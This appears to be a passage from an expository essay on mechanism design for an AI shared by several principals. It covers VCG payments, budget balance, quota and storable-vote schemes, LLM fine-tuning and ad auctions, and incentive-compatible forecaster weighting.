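In effect, Bob's report gives Alice a price list.

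| Option | Worth to Alice | Price to Alice | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |

Alice can still get a by doubling her numbers or by claiming that b is worthless to her. But she would then pay 0.8 and net 0.2, less than the 0.3 she gets by being honest.

The general proof is short. Let *x* be the chosen option, *U*(*x*) its true value to Alice, *V*(*x*) the value that Bob reports for it, and *M* the highest value that he reports for anything. Alice pays *M* − *V*(*x*), so her net gain is

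*U*(*x*) − [*M* − *V*(*x*)] = [*U*(*x*) + *V*(*x*)] − *M*.

Alice's report can't change *M*. The part in brackets is her true value plus Bob's reported value, and if she is honest, the AI chooses the option that maximizes this sum. So she can't do better with any other report, whatever Bob reports. With more principals, *V* is the others' combined value and the proof is the same.

The principals' weights don't have to be equal. If Bob's weight is twice Alice's, the AI maximises the weighted sum and charges Alice twice what Bob loses, and the same proof works. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) describes a theorem by Roberts showing that these weighted VCG mechanisms are essentially the only strategyproof ones when there are three or more options and no limits on what people's values might be.

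### Charging for beliefs

The same payments work when principals disagree about the facts. A policy's value to principal *j* is *j*'s expected utility, E*ⱼ*[*Uⱼ*; policy], calculated from *j*'s own prior. The AI chooses the policy with the highest total value and charges each principal for what the others lose by their own estimates. The proof doesn't depend on where the values come from, so reporting beliefs honestly is also a dominant strategy. The likelihood-updated rule would choose the same policy if it started from equal weights, so VCG payments make that rule strategyproof.

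In the original cake example, with the utilities of 0, 20 and 30 read as money, the best policy is the bet on the colour, which is worth 27 to each principal. Without Alice, the robot would give Bob the whole cake whatever its colour, which is worth 30 to him, so she pays the 3 he loses. Bob pays 3 for the same reason, and each nets 24. Without payments, Alice's claim to be only 50% sure of red raised her expected utility to 29 and lowered Bob's to 18. With payments, that lie would cost her 12, so she would net 17 instead of 24.

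The AI doesn't need to separate Alice's beliefs from her utilities either. A policy's value to her depends only on the products of her probabilities and utilities, so the problem of state-dependent utility doesn't arise.

However, the payments must not depend on what the AI observes. Suppose the AI could also arrange for Bob to pay Alice a sum *S* if the cake is red and for Alice to pay Bob *S* if it is green. Alice expects to gain 0.9*S* − 0.1*S* = 0.8*S*, and Bob expects to gain the same. If both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings, they will want *S* to be as large as possible. The total of their expected utilities then has no maximum, so the AI has no best policy.

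Fixing all payments before the AI observes anything avoids this, although it doesn't stop principals from betting with each other privately. Principals who dislike risk would limit their stakes. But a dollar is then worth more to them after some outcomes than after others, and the proof assumes that a dollar always has the same value.

### When one principal's evidence matters to another

VCG also assumes that Alice has no information that would change what Bob's options are worth to him. This holds in Critch and Russell's model, where the principals know each other's priors and still disagree, but not when principals disagree because they have seen different evidence. Economists call the latter case "interdependent values".

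Suppose that only Alice has tested b and c, and that Bob's values for them depend on her results. If she reports honestly, the numbers are as before, and she nets 0.3. If she falsely reports that neither would be worth more than 0.1 to Bob, the AI concludes that a is best for both of them. It chooses a and charges her nothing, because Bob appears to lose nothing. Alice nets 1, and Bob gets 0.2.

Changing the payments won't solve this. If the price of an option depended on the test results Alice reported, she would report whichever results made the option she wanted cheapest. So once Bob has reported, the price of each option must be the same whatever results Alice reports. Two versions of Alice who place the same value on each option but have different test results would then face the same prices, so they would get the same option unless there was an exact tie. But the best option for the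 two principals together may depend on the test results.

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved much more generally that when each principal's private information has more than one dimension, an efficient rule can be Bayesian incentive compatible only in exceptional cases, such as when values are private. This is true even if an outsider covers any deficit. The proof assumes that each principal's information is statistically independent of the others'. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation would make efficient, incentive-compatible rules possible, but warn that the known schemes are unintuitive and may require unlimited payments when the correlation is weak.

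A more practical solution is for the AI to choose an option straight away but calculate the payments later, after it has observed the true state of the world. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) proposes this after showing that payments based only on reports can fail even when each principal's evidence is a single number. With the later calculation, Alice's payment depends on what Bob really lost, so she can't reduce it by misleading the AI about the state. If the others are honest, she can't do better than to be honest too, even if she knows what they reported.

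In one of their examples, the AI must pick a number. Each principal wants it to equal an unknown quantity plus a personal bias, and loses the square of any error. Suppose Alice's bias is 2, Bob's is 0, and Alice's evidence moves the best forecast of the unknown quantity by 3. On average, the scheme charges her 1, a quarter of the squared difference between the biases, for pulling the decision towards her own bias. It also pays her 9, the square of the change in the forecast, for the information that improved the forecast.

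If the AI has only an estimate of the true state, the possible gain from lying shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, under some technical conditions. Two limits matter more for a shared AI. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the principals started with the same prior and differ only in their evidence. The AI must also learn the state whichever option it chose. In the example above, after choosing a, it would have to find out how good b and c would have been for Bob.

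### Balancing the budget

Under VCG, Alice and Bob together pay 0.7 for an option worth a total of 1.3 to them. If an outsider keeps this money, each nets 0.3. They would both be better off tossing a coin between a and c, which needs no payments and is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob.

Returning the money to the principals gives them new reasons to lie. Suppose Alice receives Bob's payment, which equals the 0.4 she loses when the AI chooses b over a. She can raise the payment to 0.49 by reporting that b is worth only 0.51 to her, and b still wins by 1.21 to 1.2.

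No other refund solves this for two principals whose values can vary continuously. In that case, every strategyproof payment rule for the efficient choice consists of VCG payments plus, for each principal, an amount that doesn't depend on its own report. The payments can always cancel out only if the highest total value is the sum of one part that depends only on Alice's report and another that depends only on Bob's. In the example, the highest total is 1.3. It would be 1 if only one of them cared about the decision, and 0 if neither did. If the total were such a sum, the totals for both caring and neither caring would add up to the same amount as the totals for only Alice caring and only Bob caring, but 1.3 + 0 is less than 1 + 1.

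The budget can balance if honesty only has to be best on average over what the other principals might report. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet developed the best-known scheme, the expected-externality mechanism, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979). The AI pays each principal the utility the others can expect given that principal's report, and collects the money from the others. Alice's expected payoff is her own expected utility plus Bob's, minus an amount that depends only on Bob's report. Her report can therefore affect only the sum of their expected utilities, and the AI maximises that sum if she reports honestly.

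In the previous section's example, two opposed principals have stakes of 0.9 or 0.1, and without payments each gets 0.25 on average instead of the efficient 0.35. Bob can expect 0.475 if Alice claims 0.1 but only 0.225 if she claims 0.9, so the larger claim costs her the difference, 0.25. When their claims differ, the one who claimed 0.9 gets their option and pays the other 0.25, and when the claims match, no money changes hands. Honesty is then best for both, and each gets 0.35 on average.

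The AI has to know how likely each stake is. Suppose there is also a middle stake of 0.5, and all three are equally likely. Claiming 0.9 instead of 0.5 now costs Alice 0.233. If her stake is 0.5 and she finds out that Bob's is too, the false claim raises her chance of winning from one half to certainty. She lies because that is worth 0.25 to her, which is more than the claim costs.

How often this kind of scheme works depends on what principals believe about each other. *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, reports that efficient rules with balanced budgets "nearly always" exist. *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, also by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, shows that with two people and more than three types each, no such rule exists for whole ranges of beliefs, which matters for an AI with only two owners.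 *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) extends the expected-externality mechanism to cases where a common shock affects everyone's values, and finds that full efficiency and a balanced budget together conflict with even a weak robustness requirement.

### Principals who can refuse

Whether Alice will agree to pay depends on what happens if she refuses. If the AI would then serve only Bob, she would get c, and under VCG an honest principal never does worse by taking part than by staying out on those terms. But if she can block the project and use her own AI, which is worth 0.4 to her, she will refuse to pay 0.3 for b, since that would leave her with only 0.3.

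Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this problem can be unavoidable. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, and either value might be higher, no rule can make honest reporting each party's best choice on average, carry out every beneficial sale, work without outside money and leave both willing to take part. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that this result follows from the conflict between balanced budgets and voluntary participation under VCG.

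In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, payments between a buyer and a seller cannot both keep them honest and ensure every beneficial sale. The seller values an object at $0 or $80 and the buyer values it at $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. If every beneficial sale takes place, an $80 seller sells half the time and must at least break even. A $0 seller could pretend to be an $80 seller and gain $80 more than that seller would on each sale, so the payment rule must leave him at least $40 on average to keep him honest. For the same reason, it must leave a $100 buyer at least $40. Each of these types occurs half the time, so together they need at least $40 on average. But the sales create gains of $100, $20, $20 and $0 in the four possible cases, an average of only $35. Either someone else must contribute the other $5, or some beneficial sales must fall through.

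A state that could build its own AI is like the seller, because it already has something whose value only it can judge. This problem is smaller in large markets than when two states bargain over one AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites work by Wilson showing that auctions with many buyers and sellers become more efficient as traders join.

### Payments in language-model training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share the cost of training one language model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which assigns a score to every possible response. The provider trains the language model to maximise the groups' total expected reward, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

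Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. If its scores are all above zero and not all equal, it can gain by understating its score for the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. Rescaling the scores to a common maximum or a common total doesn't prevent this. If payments charge each group for the loss it causes the others, including any increase in the penalty, reporting its size and rewards honestly is a dominant strategy. An honest group never pays more than the trained model is worth to it, although it might still have done better with a model of its own.

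The result holds approximately when there are small errors in the scores. If the scores the provider uses are within *ε* of those that a group of size *w* reported, the group can gain at most 2*wε* by reporting a false reward model. For a group of five and an error of 0.01, this limit is 0.1, compared with a maximum possible value of 5 when scores run from 0 to 1.

The main drawback is the extra computation. To find out how the other groups would have fared without a given group, the provider must train another model, so *n* groups require *n* extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may end up paying some groups.

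They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones, and again with groups that cared about different qualities in summaries. A group could get a model it preferred by exaggerating its size or how far its tastes differed from the other group's. But its payment rose by more than the gain was worth, so honesty was best in every case tested. The experiment confirms that the calculation works on a real model, but it tested only these two kinds of lie and involved no one with money at stake.

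### Payments for a single reply

Training leaves time for some extra runs, but an AI that answers many questions needs a method that uses less computation. If the AI only approximates the best answer, VCG can fail to make honesty the best strategy, because the proof requires the AI to find the option with the highest total. When the AI chooses a reasonably good option instead, a principal might get one they prefer by lying.

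*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem with an auction called MOSAIC. A language model writes several candidate replies to a user's question, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The auction then picks a reply at random, favouring those that advertisers value and those that a model without advertising would be likely to give. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches the best possible balance between these two aims. Payments based on a theorem by Rochet make honest reporting a dominant strategy for any set of candidates, however small.

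Suppose an advertiser values one candidate reply at 1 and another at 0, and the two would be equally likely without its influence. With the auction's balancing parameter set to 1, an honest report raises the chance of the first reply to 73%. The advertiser pays 0.11 on average and nets 0.62. Claiming a value of 3 raises the chance to 95%, but the payment rises to 0.50 and the net gain falls to 0.45. The payment depends on how far the report shifts the probabilities, and the last few percentage points are the most expensive.

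In 1,250 test runs with two simulated advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the best possible result, using about as much computation as five ordinary queries. The candidates were useful only when the model wrote them with a short description of each advertiser. Advertisers supply these descriptions themselves, and the proof of honesty covers only how they value the candidates, so the platform has to check the descriptions separately.

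Soumalias and colleagues can't guarantee that every advertiser benefits, because the AI will answer the user anyway, and its reply may be bad for an advertiser whether or not that advertiser takes part. They do prove that an honest advertiser who dislikes none of the candidate replies never expects a loss.

Later work deals with people who can't put a price on every outcome. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) ask each person *K* questions about which of two outcomes they prefer, estimate their costs from the answers and calculate VCG payments from the estimates. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. They tested the method on paying households to shift their electricity use. It assumes that costs depend in a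 simple way on known features of the outcome, and nobody has shown that this holds for preferences about an AI's behaviour. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) extends VCG to advertisements that several companies create together with a model, using a search method that reduces the need for computationally demanding evaluations.

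Engineers can also train a neural network to set the payments, but they then lose the proof that honesty is in each principal's interest. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, report that such networks can seem to reward honesty during training until a more thorough search finds profitable lies. Even a proven mechanism relies on participants recognising that honesty is in their interest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), some language models bid more truthfully than others in a VCG auction. AI agents that report for principals might therefore submit false reports that gain the principals nothing.

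### Influence for those who can pay

The most common objection to payments is that they give the rich more say. VCG measures how much people care by how much they would pay, which also depends on how much money they have. Suppose Alice becomes so rich that a dollar matters half as much to her as before. Her honest values in money double, so a beats b by 2.2 to 1.9. She pays 0.8, which matters to her only as much as 0.4 did before, while Bob pays nothing and gets 0.2 from a. Her wealth has the same effect on the decision as the multiplier she used to lie when there were no payments, but now her report is honest.

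Having too little cash is just as serious a problem. If Alice had only 0.2 to spend, she could not afford b at 0.3 and would have to settle for c, which is worthless to her, even though she cares just as much about the decision.

Limited budgets can also break an assumption that VCG relies on, which is that the extra amount someone would pay for a rather than b doesn't depend on what b costs. This may not hold for people who are short of money. Ma and colleagues take the usual range of possible preferences and add a single type of person for whom the assumption fails. They consider rules that don't use chance, allow every option to win, never pay anyone and never leave an honest person worse off than getting their worst option for free. With at least three options, the only strategyproof rules of this kind are then dictatorships, in which one person chooses from a fixed price list. The result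 concerns rules that must work for every possible preference, so it doesn't apply to an AI that knows its principals can afford the payments.

One reply is to give poorer principals more weight. If Bob's weight is twice that of the newly rich Alice, b wins again by 2.6 to 2.4. Alice pays 0.6, which matters to her as much as the 0.3 she paid before she was rich. This exactly cancels the effect of her wealth, but the AI must know how much a dollar matters to each principal. It can't find out by asking, because everyone would claim to be poor. Public accounts might give a rough estimate for firms and states.

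Others reply that those who give way should receive the money. Under the expected-externality mechanism, the principal with the smaller claim gets 0.25 for letting the other choose. That is fair compensation if money can adequately replace what the principal gave up. Money seems a much less adequate replacement when the decision concerns a state's security or a citizen's rights. Bahel and Sprumont's argument that citizens should have an equal say regardless of wealth is strongest in these cases.

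Banning payments may not make states or large firms equal either. A rich state that can't buy influence over a shared AI can spend the same money on its own AI, which is the race Critch hoped to avoid. There are practical objections too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) avoids payments because they are "often impractical in real-world applications". Charging each of the many people whose feedback trains a model would be difficult, but two firms that already have a contract could add VCG payments to it. Where cash is unacceptable, the AI could give everyone equal credits that can be spent only on influence.

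## The view that principals should spend a limited budget of influence

An AI that makes many decisions can ration influence without using money. A principal who gets its way on one decision gives up some say over others, so a rich principal loses as much by exaggerating as a poor one.

In the earlier example, Alice and Bob always want different options, and each has a stake of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. For a single decision without payments, no honest rule can give both of them more than 0.25 on average, although the efficient rule would give each 0.35. Now suppose they face two such decisions and each must mark exactly one as important. If only one of them marks a decision, that person gets their way on that decision. Otherwise the AI tosses a coin.

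Bob is equally likely to mark either decision, so Alice has a 3/4 chance of winning the decision she marks and a 1/4 chance of winning the other. If her stakes are 0.9 and 0.1, marking the higher-stakes decision gives her an expected total of 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.7, and marking the other gives her 0.3. If her stakes are equal, it doesn't matter which she marks. On average, each of them gets 0.30 per decision, which recovers half of the loss.

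### Reports that must match known frequencies

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) turned this idea into a general rule. The AI faces *K* independent copies of a decision and knows how often each principal has each possible preference. Each principal reports its preferences for all *K* copies, and the reports must match those frequencies. If Alice has a high stake half the time, she must claim a high stake in exactly half of the decisions. The AI then applies the efficient rule to each decision as if the reports were true.

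In the example, each principal's average utility per decision rises with the number of decisions linked.

| Decisions linked | Average utility per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.342 |
| No limit | 0.35 |

The remaining loss comes from bad luck. If Alice happens to have high stakes in 56 of 100 decisions, she must describe six of them as low-stakes. Such mismatches shrink as a share of all decisions roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving the loss takes about four times as many decisions.

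In other cases, linking a few decisions can be enough. Jackson and Sonnenschein consider an object that is worth 1 or 10 to each of two people. Tossing a coin yields a total of 5.5 on average, and giving the object to whoever values it most yields 7.75. Linking two such decisions yields 7.19 per decision, and linking six yields 7.69, under an improved version of the rule in which the AI helps to place any claims that can't be true.

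The proof that honesty is in Alice's interest relies on the AI's rule being efficient. Suppose Alice swaps two of her reports, calling a high stake low and a low stake high. Bob still faces the same mix of reports from her, so on average the swap doesn't affect him. If it helped her, the rule could be changed to make her better off without hurting him, so it would not be efficient. She therefore has no reason to shuffle her true preferences among the decisions. She also doesn't need to guess Bob's strategy, because his reports must match his frequencies too. If she is honest, she gets close to her share under the efficient rule whatever he does, so every equilibrium must approach the efficient result as *K* grows.

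She may still lie more often than the quota forces her to. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) correct the original theorem on this point. Suppose she must report each of the types A, B and C once, but her true types are A, A and B. She could report A, C, B and lie only once. But if being treated as C would be terrible for her when her type is A, she will prefer to report A, B, C and lie twice. The share of false reports still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows.

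With three or more principals, the AI must also watch for coordination. Each principal's reports might match its own frequencies while several principals claim high stakes in the same decisions, so that another principal is outnumbered whenever a decision matters to it. Jackson and Sonnenschein have the AI check whether the combined reports look like independent draws, and replace suspicious ones with random reports. This could penalise honest principals, but the probability falls to zero as *K* grows.

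Linking also reduces a problem that payments between the parties couldn't solve. Without outside money, Myerson's buyer and seller could not report honestly and still complete every beneficial sale. If they trade many objects at once, and each must claim their higher value for half of the objects and their lower value for the rest, nearly every beneficial sale takes place. Either side can refuse the whole package but will rarely want to.

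Letting sellers refuse individual sales would make misreporting profitable again. Suppose a seller has ten objects, five worth $80 to her and five worth nothing. She could report the valuable objects as worthless and the worthless ones as worth $80, then withdraw the valuable five, saying that the quota had forced her to undervalue them. She would get an average of $45 each for the worthless five instead of $30. A state that can opt out of individual decisions by a shared AI could misreport in the same way.

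### Votes that principals can save or move

The quota rule requires knowing the frequencies of the principals' preferences. Several voting schemes drop this requirement and let the principals decide how to spread their influence.

Alessandra Casella's storable votes give each person one vote per decision, to use then or save for later. In the example with two decisions, Alice should vote at once if her first stake is 0.9 and save her vote if it is 0.1, provided Bob does the same. This gives each of them 0.30 per decision, the same as marking one decision did, and neither has to know the second stake in advance. Casella proved that an equilibrium with storable votes can be better for everyone than separate votes, but Jackson and Sonnenschein note that there are many equilibria and there may not always be an improvement. They report that in laboratory experiments by Casella and Thomas Palfrey,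 people used their votes in ways that achieved, at least roughly, some of the gains.

Under qualitative voting, people get a fixed number of votes to distribute among a known list of issues. This lets them cast votes early that would only be available later under storable votes. Hortala-Vallve (2007) points out in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* that how well either scheme works depends on the distribution of preferences. The AI can run both schemes without knowing that distribution, but voters need some idea of it to decide where a vote will matter. If Alice learns that Bob has put no votes on the first issue, she needs only one vote there, however much she cares about it.

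In quadratic voting, *v* votes on one issue cost *v*² credits, so each extra vote costs more than the last. Suppose Alice has 100 credits and stakes of 0.9 and 0.3 in two decisions, and that each vote adds the same amount to her chance of winning. If votes cost one credit each, she would spend all 100 on the first decision. With quadratic prices, she does best to buy votes in proportion to her stakes. She buys about 9.5 votes on the first decision for 90 credits and 3.2 on the second for 10, so her votes show that she cares three times as much about the first.

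Votes add the same amount to the chance of winning if the AI decides by lottery. Hortala-Vallve gives a rule that works like this, although he doesn't describe it in terms of credits. The AI rescales each person's stakes so that their squares add up to 1, counting a stake as positive if the person is in favour and negative if not. It then approves each proposal with probability

1/2 + (sum of the rescaled stakes) / 2*n*,

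where *n* is the number of people. This is strategyproof, so neither the AI nor the voters need to know anything about the distribution of preferences. If Alice has stakes of 0.9 and 0.1 and Bob, who opposes her on both, has stakes of 0.1 and 0.9, each wins the decision they care about with probability 72%.

The drawback is that the AI sometimes rejects proposals that everybody wants. If Alice and Bob both have a stake of 0.9 in the first decision and both favour the second proposal with a stake of 0.1, the second proposal passes only 56% of the time. Hortala-Vallve proves that however many decisions the AI links, no strategyproof rule can both respond to how much people care and always approve what everyone supports. A strategyproof rule must treat 2*u* like *u*, so only a person's relative stakes can count. He shows that any such rule amounts to letting each person divide a single point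 among the decisions.

The quota rule escapes this theorem because honesty only has to be best on average, and because the AI knows the frequencies in advance.

### Buying options with tokens

Votes suit decisions with two options. For more complicated choices, the AI can give each principal an equal supply of tokens and charge VCG prices in them, as Braverman proposes. Over many rounds, the principals adjust the weights on their utilities to get the most from their tokens. A principal then gains nothing by exaggerating all its utilities, because it can raise its weight openly and must pay for the result either way.

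If this process settles, every principal either has what it wants most or has used up its tokens. Those that have used up their tokens have each imposed the same total cost, in tokens, on the others. Braverman proves that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a principal's choices of weight fall at most *ε* short of the best it could have done in hindsight, misreporting its utilities can gain it at most 2*ε*. The AI needs no information about how preferences are distributed. But the proof applies only to the options the process offers the principal, and there is no general proof that the process will settle.

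Braverman gets a firmer result for allocating *n* items among *n* people by lottery. There is always a way to rescale their utilities so that the VCG prices form a market equilibrium with equal budgets. The budgets then set the scale on which the AI compares utilities, so no one has to choose a normalisation.

### Weight as the stake when principals report beliefs

Quotas can also restrain someone who supplies evidence. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), a decision-maker fixes in advance how often it will take each action, whatever evidence it receives. An adviser can then influence when the decision-maker takes each action, but not how often. The paper shows that such quotas remain optimal when the decision-maker doesn't know the adviser's preferences or what evidence the adviser could produce.

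For predictions, the likelihood-updated rule already provides a budget, because principals stake their weight on what they expect to happen. To remedy false claims of certainty, Roughgarden and Schrijvers update weights with a proper scoring rule. This assumes that experts care about the absolute size of their weights. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that a forecaster's influence depends on their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight doesn't change anyone's influence.

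A principal's best lie changes if she cares about her share. Suppose Alice is 70% sure that a cake is red, Bob reports 90%, and they start with equal weights under the likelihood-updated rule. An honest report gives Alice an expected share of 53.1%, while claiming to be certain that the cake is red gives her only 36.8%. Her best report is about 74%, which raises her expected share to 53.3%. Bob loses most of his weight anyway if the cake is green, so Alice gains by moving some probability to red, where he is a stronger rival.

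Proper scoring rules don't remove this temptation by themselves. Freeman and colleagues show this for a standard machine-learning method, the multiplicative weights update, which multiplies each forecaster's weight by 1 − *η* × loss. Here *η* sets how fast weights change, and the loss is the squared error, a proper score. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely and two others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the first forecaster keeps is a larger share of the total. She therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 50%, which improves her score in that case. With *η* = 0.5, her best report is about 53%, but this increases her expected share by only about 0.02 percentage points.

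### Honest weights through wagering

Freeman and colleagues' solution borrows from wagering mechanisms, in which people bet on their own forecasts and the total paid out always equals the total staked. Each forecaster's stake is a fraction *η* of their current share, at most one half. After each outcome, the AI sets

new share = old share × [1 − *η*(own loss − average loss)],

where the average gives each forecaster a weight equal to their share. Forecasters who do better than average gain exactly what the others lose, so the shares always add up to 1 without any further rescaling. That rescaling was what created the temptation to lie. Now a forecaster's new share falls in a straight line as their own loss rises, and they can't affect anything else in the formula. They maximise their expected share by minimising their expected loss, and with a proper score that means being honest.

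According to *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024), every honest rule in a broad class of rules that update shares directly must be a wagering mechanism of this kind.

The AI also wants good predictions. Researchers measure these by regret, which is the AI's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster. With *K* forecasters and *T* events, the honest update keeps expected regret to at most

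2√(*T* ln *K*).

The proof uses the fact that no share can exceed 1. The best forecaster starts with a share of 1/*K*, and each round multiplies it by the bracket in the formula above. If the AI did much worse than this forecaster, that share would exceed 1. Taking logarithms shows that regret is at most (ln *K*)/*η* + *ηT*, and choosing *η* = √(ln *K* / *T*) gives the bound. With two principals and 10,000 predictions, the bound is about 167, or 0.017 per prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. The fraction at stake is then less than 1% per round, so weight moves slowly.

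Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football games. They drew small groups from the few hundred people who had predicted all 267 games in a season. The honest update had almost the same regret as the multiplicative weights update when both used the same forecasts. Hedge, another standard method, did better than both, as theory predicts for squared error, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. Because the forecasts had already been made, the test measured the methods' accuracy but not whether people would have reported differently under each.

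The honest update removes the incentive to lie only for forecasters who care about nothing beyond their share in the next round. Someone who looks further ahead may gain by lying, though only a negligible amount in Freeman and colleagues' examples. They also propose a lottery that removes this incentive. For each event, the lottery draws one winner at random, giving forecasters with smaller losses a better chance. The AI then follows whoever has won the most events. Since another win can only help, a forecaster who cares about any future round should maximise their chance of winning each event.

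Freeman and colleagues could not prove that their lottery kept regret low. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning with Non-Myopic Experts*, proved it for a variant that gives forecasters penalty points and follows whoever has the fewest. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its regret grows in proportion to √(*TN*) over *T* rounds with *N* forecasters. Honesty is strictly best however much a forecaster cares about each future round. The proof assumes that forecasters treat the rounds as independent, so they don't expect one outcome to help them predict the next. This assumption fails if a principal thinks that all the cakes come from one bakery and that the first will reveal which colour the bakery prefers.

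### When principals care about the decisions

All these proofs assume that forecasters want weight for its own sake, whereas a principal of a shared AI wants weight in order to win decisions. The original cake example shows how much this difference matters.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, stake half of them under the wagering rule and report honestly, a red cake moves the weights only to 60% for Alice and 40% for Bob. The robot then splits the cake, because splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Alice would score 0.6 × 30 = 18. It also splits a green cake, so Alice and Bob miss out on the bet that each valued at 27. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is ex ante efficient only if the weights follow the likelihoods, so an update that moves them differently can give up improvements that both principals wanted.

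If Alice and Bob staked all their weight, the bet would be restored. The shares would move to 70% and 30%, and whoever had predicted the colour better would get the whole cake. But Alice would again have a reason to lie. If she reports 70% red instead of 90%, her share after a red cake is 68%, which is still enough to get all of it. After a green cake, Bob's share is only 62%, so they split it. Her expected utility rises from 27 to 29, as it did when she lied under the likelihood-updated rule, and Bob's falls to 18. The lie reduces her expected share of the weight from 66% to 65%.

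Only a penalty for lying therefore carries over to the principals, who will weigh it against what a lie would win. Losing one percentage point of weight could matter a great deal if the AI has thousands of decisions left to make, but much less if this is the biggest decision, and not at all if it is the last. The forecasters in Komiyama and colleagues' model can still win a prize after the final round, but the principals have no use for weight once the AI stops making decisions.

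### Wrong frequencies and rare crises

Quotas depend on the AI's estimate of how often principals have each kind of preference. Suppose it estimates that Alice and Bob each have high stakes half the time, but Alice has them 80% of the time. Over many decisions she can mark only half of them as important, so her utility per decision is 0.41 instead of the 0.545 she would get under the efficient rule. Bob gets 0.35 instead of 0.275. Their total of 0.76 is below the efficient 0.82 but well above the 0.62 they would get from tossing coins. The error mostly moves utility from one principal to the other, so both have a reason to dispute the estimate. If the AI asked them for the frequencies, each would overstate how often they have high stakes.

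Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, measure how sensitive quotas are to such errors. They also derive an upper limit on how often quotas lead to wrong decisions when the number of decisions is finite, and prove that no rule without payments can guarantee a lower limit. For votes between two options, Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest a version in which each principal ranks the decisions by importance, and the AI settles a tied vote in favour of whoever ranked that decision higher. This version needs less information, because the AI has to know only that strong feelings are as likely on one side as on the other.

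A rare crisis is harder to handle. Suppose that one decision in a thousand has a stake of 50 for Alice, and the AI links 100 decisions. The expected number of crises is 0.1, which the quota rounds to zero, so she can never report a crisis except as an ordinary high stake. If Bob has marked the same decision for a stake of 0.9, the AI tosses a coin, and she loses 25 on average compared with getting her way. Linking 100 ordinary decisions gains her only about 9 in total. The limit theorem doesn't help until the AI makes enough decisions for crises to become routine, and two states may not want to wait that long.

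The decisions must also be similar enough to trade against each other. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the AI can sort a long, varied series of decisions into groups of similar problems and link those within each group. They leave open how far it can usefully link unlike problems, such as a bargain and a public project. If a principal's preferences are perfectly correlated across decisions, linking gains nothing, because the principal has no decision it cares less about and would give up in exchange.

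### Saving influence for the end

With storable votes and tokens, a principal can save for a crisis, but it has to guess how much to save. Braverman gives an example in which a token is worth one unit of utility in the first half of the process and is equally likely to be worth nothing or two units in the second half. Whatever share of its tokens a principal saves, at least half the time it will end up with at least a third less utility than it could have had. Braverman's guarantee of honesty holds only when such losses are small, so it can fail when the future is hard to predict.

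Saving votes also creates a risk for the other principals. With ten decisions and storable votes, Bob could abstain from the first nine and cast ten votes on the last. This is usually a bad strategy, because Alice wins nine decisions unopposed. But if the last decision determines who will control the AI afterwards, winning it may matter more to Bob than losing the other nine.

The quota rule prevents this, because a principal must make one report on every decision and can't combine several into a stronger one. Principals might still use up their strongest reports early, but Jackson and Sonnenschein show that they can't gain much by it if they care almost as much about later decisions as about earlier ones. The quota rule also prevents a principal from concentrating its influence on an emergency. An AI that uses tokens could compromise by letting them expire after a set number of decisions.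 A shorter expiry period would make a takeover at the end more difficult but leave each principal with less to spend in an emergency.

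## The view that an AI should learn from actions that are costly to fake

The rules so far all depend on what principals tell the AI, whether in numbers, votes or tokens. The AI could instead watch what they do and infer what they want. If Alice has to live with the choices she makes in front of it, she will be worse off if she pretends to want something else.

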